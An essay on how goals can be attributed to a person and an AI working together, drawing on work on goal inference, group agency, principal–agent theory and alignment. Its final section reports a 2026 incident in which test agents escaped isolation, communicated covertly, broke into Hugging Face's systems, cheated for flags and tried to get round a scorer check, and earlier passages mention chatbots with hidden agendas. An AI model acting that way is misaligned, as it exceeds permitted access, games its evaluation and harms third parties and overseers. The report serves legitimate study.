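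The remedy of updating the objective has the same weakness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the proxy change but assume that the person's utility stays the same. A system that can influence its users might lead them to ask for things that are easier to provide, and every update would then accurately reflect their changed wishes.

### Writing the goals down

Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, propose that AI tools for office work keep an explicit record of a person's goals, which both the person and the AI can consult and revise. For example, the right summary of a report depends on whether the user is preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project, and users often don't say which.

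Each goal in the record answers up to seven questions:

- **What** outcome does the person want, and what would count as success?
- **Who** is responsible for it?
- **Who else** has a stake in it or will see the result?
- **When** does it have to happen?
- **Where** are the relevant files and tools?
- **Why** does it matter, or which broader goals does it serve?
- **How** will the person achieve it, or which smaller goals lead to it?

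The answers to the last two questions link the goals into a network. The record also includes which goals the person stated and which the AI inferred, whether each one is still active, and how it has changed. When the person makes a request, the AI looks up the relevant goals and uses them to decide what to do. If this changes its answer substantially, it shows the person its assumptions so that they can correct any that are wrong.

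Such a record could reduce several limits. It supplies shared context, so a short request can convey more, and an unanswered question in the record may show that the person left something out. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people who listed their objectives often left out ones they later recognised as important. The history of changes would also let someone compare their present goals with earlier ones and notice a shift they hadn't intended.

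This is a proposal, and its designers haven't yet tested a complete system. They name several difficulties:

- An AI has to infer goals from what people have already done, such as documents they wrote and meetings they attended, but goals concern the future. It may explain someone's past behaviour well and still misjudge what they want next.
- Researchers have little to check the inferences against. People's own reports of their goals are incomplete, and the goals change.
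- The record goes out of date, but asking users to confirm every change would be a burden. Exploratory work, such as research, may also need goals that stay vague.
- An AI with an accurate record may still act against it. Molinaro and colleagues call the record "infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution to alignment itself".
- Employers could use the record to monitor workers, or to dictate what they should pursue.

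To limit these risks, they want people to control who sees which goals, and they don't want a goal the AI inferred to count the same as one the person endorsed. They would rather have the AI suggest goals than set them. In one study they cite, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals an AI had written, although the AI's goals were just as relevant and better formulated.

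The record doesn't show which version of the person should count. If the AI always follows the latest entry, it favours the latest version by default. An endorsement is also weaker evidence if the AI helped bring it about, and Molinaro and colleagues cite research showing that AI systems shape requirements in ways users don't always recognise.

### What effectiveness implies about safety

If people can't get their goals across to a system, they can't do much with it. Johnston changed his answer on whether this makes the system safe between two versions of his post. In the earlier version, he says an ineffective system is unlikely to be dangerous, because nobody can work out how to use it for anything they couldn't already do. In the later version, he rejects this using the example of an intelligent system with one fixed goal, which is useless to almost everyone but could pursue a destructive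 goal very efficiently.

The later argument is right. The earlier one holds only for harm that someone deliberately uses the system to cause, and the system with one destructive goal needs no one to direct it. A system can be ineffective because it lacks ability or because people can't steer it, but only a lack of ability limits the harm it can do by itself.

Johnston's counterexample doesn't strictly fit his own definition of an ineffective system. The definition compares how fast a person can achieve every possible goal, and someone who wanted the same destruction could achieve it faster with the system. The example works if "ineffective" means useless for people's ordinary goals. It also shows that a system can be useless to most people but very useful to a malicious few.

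Making an AI system easier to control reduces the risk that it will do something unintended, provided nothing else changes. But it also increases the risk from malicious users, who can get their goals across more reliably. Johnston concludes that highly effective systems are probably unsafe in this second respect, since a person who can do many new things with an AI can probably do some destructive ones.

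Effectiveness is also weak evidence that a system is reliably under control. People wouldn't get much done with a system they could never steer, so a highly effective one must be controllable to some extent. But according to the earlier version of the post, such a system may still fail catastrophically often enough to matter. A system that failed this way once in 10,000 tasks would seem dependable to nearly everyone who used it, yet it would cause about 100 catastrophes over a million tasks.

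Tests of effectiveness could reveal more about danger if success at harmless tasks predicted success at harmful ones. Johnston imagines a person and an AI who can plan events, publish mathematics and play games, and asks whether we could infer that they can also gain great political influence or kill large numbers of people. Nobody wants to test the harmful tasks directly, so researchers have no past cases to show how well the prediction works.

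## What goal a combined system has

To measure how well a combined system achieves its goal, we need to know what that goal is. If the AI is perfectly aligned with its user, we can use the user's goal. But if the AI's goal differs even slightly from the user's, it is unclear which one to score the result against, and the same result can be a success by one goal and a failure by the other.

Suppose a person and an AI have to send a client one of three reports, each scored out of 10 for accuracy and for how much it would please the client.

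| Report | Accuracy | Pleasing | Who picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | The person alone |
| Y | 7 | 7 | The person and the AI together |
| Z | 3 | 9 | The AI alone |

If accuracy has weight $w$ and pleasing has weight $1-w$, then X is worth $2+7w$, Y is worth 7 and Z is worth $9-6w$. Y is best when $w$ is between 0.33 and 0.71, X is best when $w$ is higher, and Z is best when it is lower. So the person and the AI together act as if they had a goal that neither of them holds.

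If the goal is accuracy alone, the pair did 2 points worse than the person would have done without the AI, but it did as well as it could if the goal is an equal mixture of accuracy and pleasing.

### The person's goal, with the AI as an instrument

The simplest view is that the goal remains the person's, because an AI is a tool and tools have no goals of their own. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers provided a stronger basis for this view in their 1998 essay *The Extended Mind*. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook for what he would otherwise forget. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the job of memory. On this account, there is only one mind, and its goals are Otto's. Clark argued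 in a 2025 article that people have always built thinking systems partly out of things outside their heads, and that using generative AI continues this practice.

The goal can be the person's even if the AI is active in pursuing it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and AI agents can form a system that has agency as a whole. To have agency, the system must act towards some objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. This involves choosing how to pursue an objective but not choosing the objective itself, and in the paper's account a human user supplies the task. A person and an AI could therefore form an agent whose only goal is the one the user gave it.

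The main objection is that Otto's notebook doesn't steer him toward a goal of its own. If it secretly changed the addresses to send him to museums that had paid for the visit, it would be odd to call its contents his memories. The AI in the example picks Z when left alone, so it does steer the person toward its own goal. Anyone who treats the AI as only an instrument has to attribute the move from X to Y to clumsiness, and so counts the AI's misalignment as low capability.

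The AI may also push towards a goal nobody chose. Ward (2025) points out in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that a system trained with a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal, so even its developers can't identify its goal just by checking the reward.

Designers sometimes give a chatbot a goal that its users don't know about. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month with Day, a companion chatbot with a hidden goal for each conversation. Some participants felt pushed when Day kept asking about the same subject, and some saw it as taking over when it said it was bored and changed the subject. Yun and colleagues conclude from interviews that the person and the chatbot built up control together, turn by turn. The interviews are weak evidence of whose goal the conversations served, because they record how control felt. But the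 set-up shows that a person can use a chatbot for their own purposes while it steers them towards different ones.

### The goal that best predicts the behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in saying a system has beliefs and goals when this helps us predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. On this view, the goal of a person and an AI working together is whatever goal best predicts the pair's choices, even if neither of them holds it.

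MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, maximum-entropy goal-directedness. To test a possible goal, they first predict how something with that goal would behave at every level of competence. For each level they choose the most random behaviour that achieves the goal to that extent, so the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the competence. For a single choice, the predicted probability of option $d$ is

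$$P_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d')}}$$

where $U(d)$ is how well the option serves the goal and $\beta$ is the level of competence. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is completely random, and as $\beta$ grows the best option becomes almost certain. The score is

$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln P_\beta(d) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of options and the average is over what the system actually does. It measures how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than a guess that gives every option the same probability.

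In one of their examples, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a guess that treats both options as equally likely, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

Suppose the person and the AI face the same choice of reports many times, and pick Y 80% of the time and X and Z 10% each. Their scores for several possible goals are:

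| Possible goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.02 |
| Pleasing only | 0.03 |
| Equal weights | 0.44 |
| Weight of 0.54 on accuracy | 0.46 |
| Highest possible with three options | 1.10 |

A weight of about 0.54 on accuracy predicts the choices best, and accuracy alone predicts them barely better than chance, so by this measure the pair is pursuing a compromise.

Under this measure, a goal and its opposite always have the same score, because $\beta$ can be negative, so a mouse that always avoided cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could add a minus sign when a system does worse than chance. The score also depends on what the observer measures. Anything that always acts the same way in a given situation gets the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does. A system can also score low because nobody measured what it was after, so a low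 score doesn't prove that it has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that a set of measurements provides.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, prefer to experiment on the system. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement. The paper therefore counts the thermostat as an agent only in combination with the process that created it.

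Their method can also distinguish a goal from a means to one. Suppose the person and the AI favour reports that please the client, perhaps only because a pleased client reads to the end. To test this, the experimenter could tell them about a client who always reads to the end, pleased or not. If they then stop favouring pleasing reports, pleasing the client was a means; if they continue, they wanted it for its own sake.

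The method doesn't always identify the right number of agents. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share one reward, it merged the two into a single agent. They regard this as an error and hope to correct it. They also discuss a learning program in which one part predicts how much reward each action will bring and another part acts on those predictions. A full description of the program contains two agents with different objectives, while a description with fewer variables contains a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate.

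An observer who sees only which report reaches the client may find that the person and the AI are one agent with one goal, while an observer who also reads the drafts and messages may find two. The main difficulty with defining the goal by prediction is that the result, and any capability score based on it, depends on what the observer decided to measure.

### A compromise between two goals

Another possibility is that the goal combines those of the two members. According to *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), under John Harsanyi's social choice theorem, a group should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If the person values only accuracy and the AI values only pleasing, with equal weights they choose Y. This explains the choice without treating either member as incompetent or ignoring the AI's goal.

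Critch studied two parties who build a machine to act for both of them, such as two countries, or a couple buying a domestic robot. They look for a Pareto optimal policy, one that nobody can improve for one party without making it worse for the other. He proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for which it maximises

$$w_1 \mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2 \mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$$

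Here $U_1$ is the first party's utility and $\mathbb{E}_1$ is the average according to that party's own beliefs, and likewise for the second. If the parties have the same beliefs, this is Harsanyi's weighted sum. If their beliefs differ, each party's weight has to change over time. After each observation, the machine multiplies the weight by the probability that the party had given to that observation.

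For example, suppose the person and the AI start with equal weights and send the client an outline before choosing a report. The person estimates a 20% chance that the client will reply within a day, and the AI estimates 80%. If the client replies, the person's weight becomes $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ and the AI's becomes $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.2 and 0.8, so accuracy has a weight of 0.2 and the pair should send Z. If the client doesn't reply, the weights are reversed and the pair should send X.

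Each member expects this rule to serve its own goal better than always sending Y.

| Rule | Accuracy the person expects | Pleasing the AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always send Y | 7 | 7 |
| Send Z if the client replies, X if not | $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 9 = 7.8$ | $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 2 = 7.6$ |

The rule works like a bet. Each member gives up influence in the case it considers unlikely in exchange for more influence in the case it expects. An observer who didn't know about the bet might conclude that the pair's goal had changed when the client replied, even though each member's own goal stayed the same.

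Critch's result describes a policy that two parties would want to agree on, and he assumes that each knows what the other believes. A user and a chatbot haven't negotiated anything, so the weights their choices imply may depend on who writes the first draft, who edits last, or how soon the person gets tired of objecting. Their combined choices may also fail to be Pareto optimal, as when blended control steered the wheelchair into the pillar, which served neither side.

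Some compromises don't fit any weights. Suppose Y scored only 5 for accuracy and 5 for pleasing. It would then be best only if the weight on accuracy were both below 0.43 and above 0.67, which is impossible. Tossing a coin between X and Z would average 6 for accuracy and 5.5 for pleasing, which is better on both counts. If the pair still picked Y, the choice could reflect a lack of competence, because the pair missed a better option, or it could reflect the pair's goals, because the pair cares about balance within each report.

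### A group agent, or no single goal

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups have beliefs and goals of their own that aren't a simple sum of their members'. They give examples of committees in which majority votes on separate questions lead to a conclusion that most members reject. To stay consistent, the committee then has to hold a view that most of its members don't.

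Something similar can happen with only two members. Suppose a person and an AI agree to send a report if it is both accurate and suitable for the client. The AI decides whether it is accurate, and the person decides whether it is suitable.

| | Accurate? | Suitable? | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | Yes | No | No |
| The person | No | Yes | No |
| The rule they agreed | Yes (the AI's verdict) | Yes (the person's verdict) | Yes |

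They send a report that each would have held back. The rule explains this decision, not either member's view. If they followed the rule consistently, it would be reasonable to say the pair has a policy of its own.

Most people and chatbots have no such rule, though. List and Pettit write about organised groups, such as companies and courts, which can notice when their views conflict and revise them. A single conversation with a chatbot usually has no procedure for this. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Solé and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in robots made from living cells, where the experimenters and the AI design tools arguably belong to the system too. The company that trained the AI to please its users may have influenced report Y as much as the person or the AI did.

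The pair may also have no single goal. One way to check is to withdraw report Z. Every set of weights that made Y the best of the three still ranks Y at least as high as X, so a pair with one fixed goal should still pick Y. But suppose the AI had pushed for Z until the person agreed to Y as a compromise. Without Z to propose, the AI might have to accept X. The pair would then choose Y over X when Z is available and X over Y when it isn't, which no fixed ranking of the reports allows. Such a pair is better described as having two goals and a process that produces different results on different occasions. Someone could still score each result by the person's goal or the AI's, but not by a goal belonging to the pair.

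Even this check is inconclusive, since a pair with a single goal might have made a mistake on one of the two occasions.

### A different goal or a worse performance

The pair that picked Y may have wanted only accuracy but been bad at getting it. Suppose smooth, agreeable writing makes a report seem more accurate than it is, so that the pair judges a report's accuracy by the average of its two scores. X then seems to have an accuracy of 5.5, Y of 7 and Z of 6, so the pair picks Y.

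A pair that cares equally about accuracy and pleasing, and judges both perfectly, would give the reports the same values. The two pairs would make the same choice from any set of reports, so watching them for longer wouldn't help tell them apart.

| What the pair wants | How it judges the reports | How far Y falls short of its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and pleasing equally | Correctly | 0 |
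| Accuracy only | Mistakes pleasing reports for accurate ones | 2 |
| Pleasing only | Assumes that accurate reports please the client | 2 |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person's behaviour as

$$\pi = p(R)$$

- $\pi$ is the policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation.
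- $R$ is the reward function, which describes what the person wants.
- $p$ is the planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes.

Their theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the policy $\pi$ whatever the reward is. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observations can't help identify the reward function. Although they wrote about individual people, the proof doesn't depend on what produces the behaviour, so it also applies to a person and an AI acting together.

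A helper that acts on a wrong guess about the reward can lose a lot of value. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper adopts, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much value as it would by making the worst possible mistake. Behaviour alone can't rule that reward function out.

An obvious reply is that the planner in the proof is absurd, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply using Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of simplicity that Legg and Hutter used in their formula for intelligence. An explanation consists of a planner and a reward function. It can't be much simpler than the behaviour it explains, because applying the planner to the reward produces that behaviour. At least three absurd explanations are almost as simple as this limit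 allows:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and fails every time.

Each of these absurd explanations needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour. Preferring simplicity therefore favours them, or at least doesn't exclude them.

Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't rule out the opposite of a sensible one. If an explanation reverses both what the person wants and how they plan to get it, the two reversals cancel out and the behaviour is the same. So a pair that tries to send accurate reports and sometimes misjudges them is about as simple to describe as a pair that wants to send inaccurate reports and nearly always makes the wrong choice for that goal.

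Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible explanation has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and within the same person over time. The problem remains even if the conjecture is false, because a sensible explanation and its opposite would still be about equally simple.

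The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't avoid the problem, because the explanation that the person wants nothing takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself.

### Adding assumptions

People infer one another's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. People can therefore infer goals despite the theorem, but only by combining the behaviour they observe with assumptions of this kind.

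The table shows what each way of assigning a goal to a combined system adds, and how the pair that wants accuracy but mistakes pleasing reports for accurate ones would be described under each.

| Approach | What it assumes | Its description of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The AI as an instrument | The goal is the person's | Wants accuracy, performs badly |
| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | Mistakes are random, and costly ones are rarer | Wants a compromise, performs well |
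| Kenton and colleagues' experiments | Each agent makes the best choice it can | Wants both accuracy and pleasing |
| Weighted sum | No change could help one member without hurting the other | Wants a compromise, performs well |

Three of the four descriptions are wrong about this pair because they allow only random mistakes or none, and the pair makes a systematic one. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same objection to methods that infer what a person wants by assuming the person's mistakes are random. Such methods fit many sets of data, but they give the wrong answer when someone repeatedly makes the same mistake. An AI that makes weak reports sound convincing would cause this kind of mistake. The instrument view is right about this pair only because the pair does want what the person wants, and it would be wrong about a pair that really had compromised.

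Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising method that starts by assuming mistakes are random, then relaxes that assumption by adjusting its model of the planner to fit a person who is systematically irrational.

### Looking beyond the behaviour

Other evidence can come from how a system works inside. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing as if his were stronger. Alice may want money and believe, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and believe he will because he seems confident. Calling makes sense for either goal, even though the two are opposites.

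If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. The reader would still have to be sure that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, and a human brain has no labels at all. An AI is easier to inspect than a brain. MacDermott and colleagues think that reverse-engineering neural networks might reveal goals more reliably than behaviour does, but in 2024 they considered such work too immature to replace behavioural measures.

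For the reports, a simpler test would be to tell the person and the AI the true accuracy scores. A pair that wanted accuracy but misjudged it should switch to X, while a pair that wanted a compromise should stay with Y. This is similar to watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. The test is probably the most useful one in practice, but it assumes that the pair believes the scores and acts on them, since a pair that wanted accuracy but ignored the correction would also stay with Y.

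The drafts could also suggest that the two had different goals, if they show the AI repeatedly softening findings the person had included. But the person accepted the final version, and the drafts may not show whether the person agreed with the changes or failed to notice them.

The result is even harder to interpret if the AI has influenced the person. Suppose that after a month with the AI, the person picks Y even when working alone. They may now care about pleasing clients and be choosing well, or they may still care only about accuracy and be choosing badly because the AI has distorted their judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves that function badly. Applying this definition requires already knowing the reward function. The definition is also very broad, because it counts even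 a failure to make the person perfectly rational as an override. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's goals might take control away from that person.

For these reasons, an observer can't separate a combined system's capability from its goal by watching what it does. To score the pair's capability, the observer has to compare the report it chose with the best one for its goal. An observer who infers the goal by assuming that the pair chooses well will find that Y was the best choice, but only because of that assumption. An observer who assumes that the goal is accuracy will find a shortfall of 2 points, but can't tell whether the pair aimed for accuracy and fell short or had a different goal.

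An induced goal, such as reproducing the pictures that Vafa and colleagues gave participants, removes part of this uncertainty. But the AI doesn't necessarily adopt the goal given to the person. If an experimenter told the person to send the most accurate report and the pair still sent Y, the AI might have been unable to recognise the better report, or it might have been aiming for a pleasing report instead of an accurate one.

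The Codex paper's test for misalignment could help to distinguish these explanations. It requires evidence that the AI can pick X when someone prompts it differently, and that it can tell that the person would prefer X. Nobody could learn either fact about the AI from the pair's choice of Y.

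## Testing a person and an AI on someone else's goals

If nobody can say what goal a person and an AI have together, an experimenter can give them one. Johnston suggested asking whether person A, working with an AI, can achieve the goals of another person, B, and called this second-order control. For example, if B wants the most accurate of three reports and can tell which one it is, researchers can score the pair by B's standard, whatever A and the AI want. They could then test the pair on many such goals and average the scores, much as Legg and Hutter average an agent's performance over many environments.

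The average would measure how useful the pair is to other people rather than how able the pair is, because A may have aims of their own. Suppose a publisher, B, hires a translator, A, who works with an AI, and the publisher scores the translation 6 out of 10 for faithfulness. The translator may have misunderstood how literal the publisher wanted it to be, or may have explained this badly to the AI. The AI may not be good enough at the language. Or the translator may prefer elegant sentences to faithful ones.

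The publisher can learn more by changing one thing at a time. If a bonus for faithfulness raises the score on the next, equally difficult book to 7, some of the shortfall probably came from what the translator wanted or how hard they tried. If a fuller explanation then raises it to 8.5, some of it also came from poor communication. The remaining 1.5 points could come from a lack of ability, the AI's bias towards fluent prose, or the translator's preference for elegance, which the bonus may have been too small to outweigh.

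Under second-order control, the publisher therefore has to steer the translator and the AI together, just as the translator has to steer the AI. The translator's own wishes can make the pair hard to steer. The test also doesn't show what the two would do if nobody set them a goal.

### The experimenter as the third party

Experiments with induced goals already have this form. When researchers ask people to reproduce a picture with an image model, the researchers are B. Participants have no reason of their own to want that picture, so researchers often pay them for success. In the experiment that compared DALL-E 2 with DALL-E 3, the top fifth of participants earned a bonus.

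Economists call B the principal and A the agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain in *Aligned with Whom?* that economists usually take the two parties' goals as given and different, and ask what incentives would make the agent act in the principal's interest. A bonus is one such incentive, but it makes people want the bonus itself. If only the best fifth earn it, someone who thinks they are far behind has little reason to keep trying. Someone who exploited a flaw in the similarity measure would earn as much as someone who made a better copy. The bonus also doesn't affect what the AI pursues.

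Tests with induced goals also leave out part of what people do when they pursue their own goals. Korinek and Balwit describe three steps at which delegation can go wrong: the principal has to work out what they want, the principal has to convey it to the agent, and the agent has to take the right actions. An induced goal removes most of the first step, which can be difficult because people's goals are often vague and conflict with one another. Someone who wants a picture for their mother's birthday has to decide what she would like, and has no target image to compare the results with.

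So these experiments can't show how often people ask for the wrong thing, how well they judge a result when there is no answer key, or when they change their minds. These things could make people's own goals harder to achieve than induced ones. But people may also find their own goals easier, because they know the background, care about the result without being paid, and can often accept any of many good results. Success with induced goals could therefore be higher or lower than success in everyday use. Researchers could test the same people on both kinds of goal. If those who did well on one also did well on the other, induced goals would at least be a good way to compare people's skill.

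### Losses along a chain

A third party adds a link, because B has to tell A what they want and A has to tell the AI. Suppose the publisher wants either footnotes or no footnotes, and each link gets this right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The AI ends up with the right answer if both links work, or if both fail and the mistakes cancel:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

For $n$ links that are each right with probability $p$, the chance is

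$$\frac{1 + (2p-1)^n}{2}$$

| Number of links | Chance that a yes-or-no goal arrives correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 55% |

After ten links, the AI does little better than tossing a coin. If there are many possible goals instead of two, mistakes rarely cancel, and the AI's chance of being right is close to $0.9^{10}$, or 35%.

The loss can also be measured in bits. If the publisher is equally likely to want footnotes or not, their choice contains 1 bit of information. A's understanding of the choice contains about 0.53 bits of that information, and the AI's contains about 0.32.

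A more intelligent AI can't recover the difference. If everything the AI knows about B's goal comes through A, the AI can't have more information about that goal than A had, by a result called the data-processing inequality. The AI can do better only with another source, such as a letter from the publisher or general knowledge of what publishers want.

Checking with B provides such a source, whereas checking with A repairs only the second link. If A has misunderstood B, A will approve an accurate version of that misunderstanding, so checking with A raises the chance of success from 82% to at most 90%. If the AI asks B instead, and B's answer always arrives correctly, the loss disappears.

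Even an unreliable answer from B helps. Suppose B's reply is right 90% of the time, independently of the earlier errors. It agrees with what the AI heard through A 76% of the time, and the AI can then be 98% sure of the answer. When they disagree, the AI can ask B again. If B gives the same reply twice, the AI follows it, and otherwise it goes by what it heard through A. With this rule, the AI is right 96% of the time overall.

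This works only if B is available and knows what they want. If B has misjudged their own goal, they will probably repeat the mistake when asked again.

Chains can be much longer than this. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person who gives a task to an AI agent, which distributes the work among thousands of other agents, until nobody can easily reconstruct who decided what. The table doesn't predict how such systems would perform, because most of the agents need only part of the goal and may be able to check it. But without another source of information, an agent can't know more about the original request than the agent that gave it the work.

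### Direct and social goals

A pair can do exactly what B wants and still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, and socially aligned if they are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account everyone the system affects.

In one example, Ted builds a program to screen résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program learns to use names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted didn't get what he wanted. In another example, Mark builds a system that recommends posts to keep people on a social network. He learns that it has greatly increased political polarisation, but carries on. The system does what Mark wants, so this is a failure of social alignment.

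If Mark had wanted to avoid polarisation but forgotten to include it in the objective, the same system would also have failed at direct alignment. An observer therefore can't classify the failure by examining the system alone.

Second-order control tests only direct alignment, with B in the operator's place. A faithful translation might satisfy the publisher while exposing a living person's medical history. To include that person in the test, someone has to decide how much their interests count against the publisher's. Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal in which a single function combines everyone's welfare, but consider it unattainable in practice. They propose that AI systems follow a partial ranking of outcomes, enforced through social norms, laws, markets and technical design.

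They also treat whoever creates, runs and controls a system as one operator, though they acknowledge that these may be different parties. With commercial chatbots they usually are, since one company trains the model, another builds a product with it, and a member of the public uses the product. AI companies publish rules for conflicts between these parties. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to the business that deploys it, then to the user. The order isn't strict, since a business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build on its models, then those of users.

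These rankings affect how to interpret a test. Suppose a bank tells its chatbot to discuss only the bank's own mortgages, and the chatbot refuses a customer's request to compare them with a rival's. The refusal looks like a steerability gap when scored by the customer's goal, because the model could have made the comparison, but it is a success when scored by the bank's. The chatbot understood the customer, and better wording shouldn't change its answer. Anyone who measures how well customers can steer the product therefore needs to know what instructions the bank gave it.

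### Whose goal the agents pursued in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test that OpenAI had set. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular security weakness. The agent has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. According to its technical report, OpenAI wanted to measure whether a model could find and exploit the weakness itself. So OpenAI was in B's position, and it seemed to have a known standard of success.

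METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' instructions clearly limited them to the intended weakness, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

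METR had an AI model label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
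| Another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these two motives are often hard to tell apart, and that it did not have time to check the labels carefully. Its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

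OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions and describes the agents as cheating by looking for answers online. Its blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), partly reconciles the two accounts. It explains that most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they kept looking for a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

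The attack didn't serve OpenAI's purpose, because a flag obtained by cheating doesn't show that a model can exploit the intended weakness. The agents' goal was more likely to pass the scorer. That goal came partly from OpenAI, which found that its training had rewarded similar cheating on other tasks and so reinforced the behaviour. In that sense, the agents pursued OpenAI's measure of success instead of the ability it was meant to measure. But the scorer they were trying to satisfy didn't exist, and they had inferred it from a research paper about the test.

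The goal of passing their own test doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, either. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, to give the others information. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. OpenAI reports that agents adopted goals from one another, while a few refused to take part.

Researchers could learn more by telling such agents, in a properly isolated copy of the test, that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted to pass would submit the flag and stop. Any that continued would have some other goal or wouldn't believe what they were told. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports such an experiment.

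METR had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, which are better evidence than behaviour alone. But its three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

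The case shows that a standard that is set from outside may still fail to reveal what B wants to know. Part of the difficulty was that many tasks may have been impossible. Of OpenAI's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent given an impossible task could help OpenAI most by saying that it was impossible and stopping. OpenAI says it is now expanding the use of scoring that rewards this.

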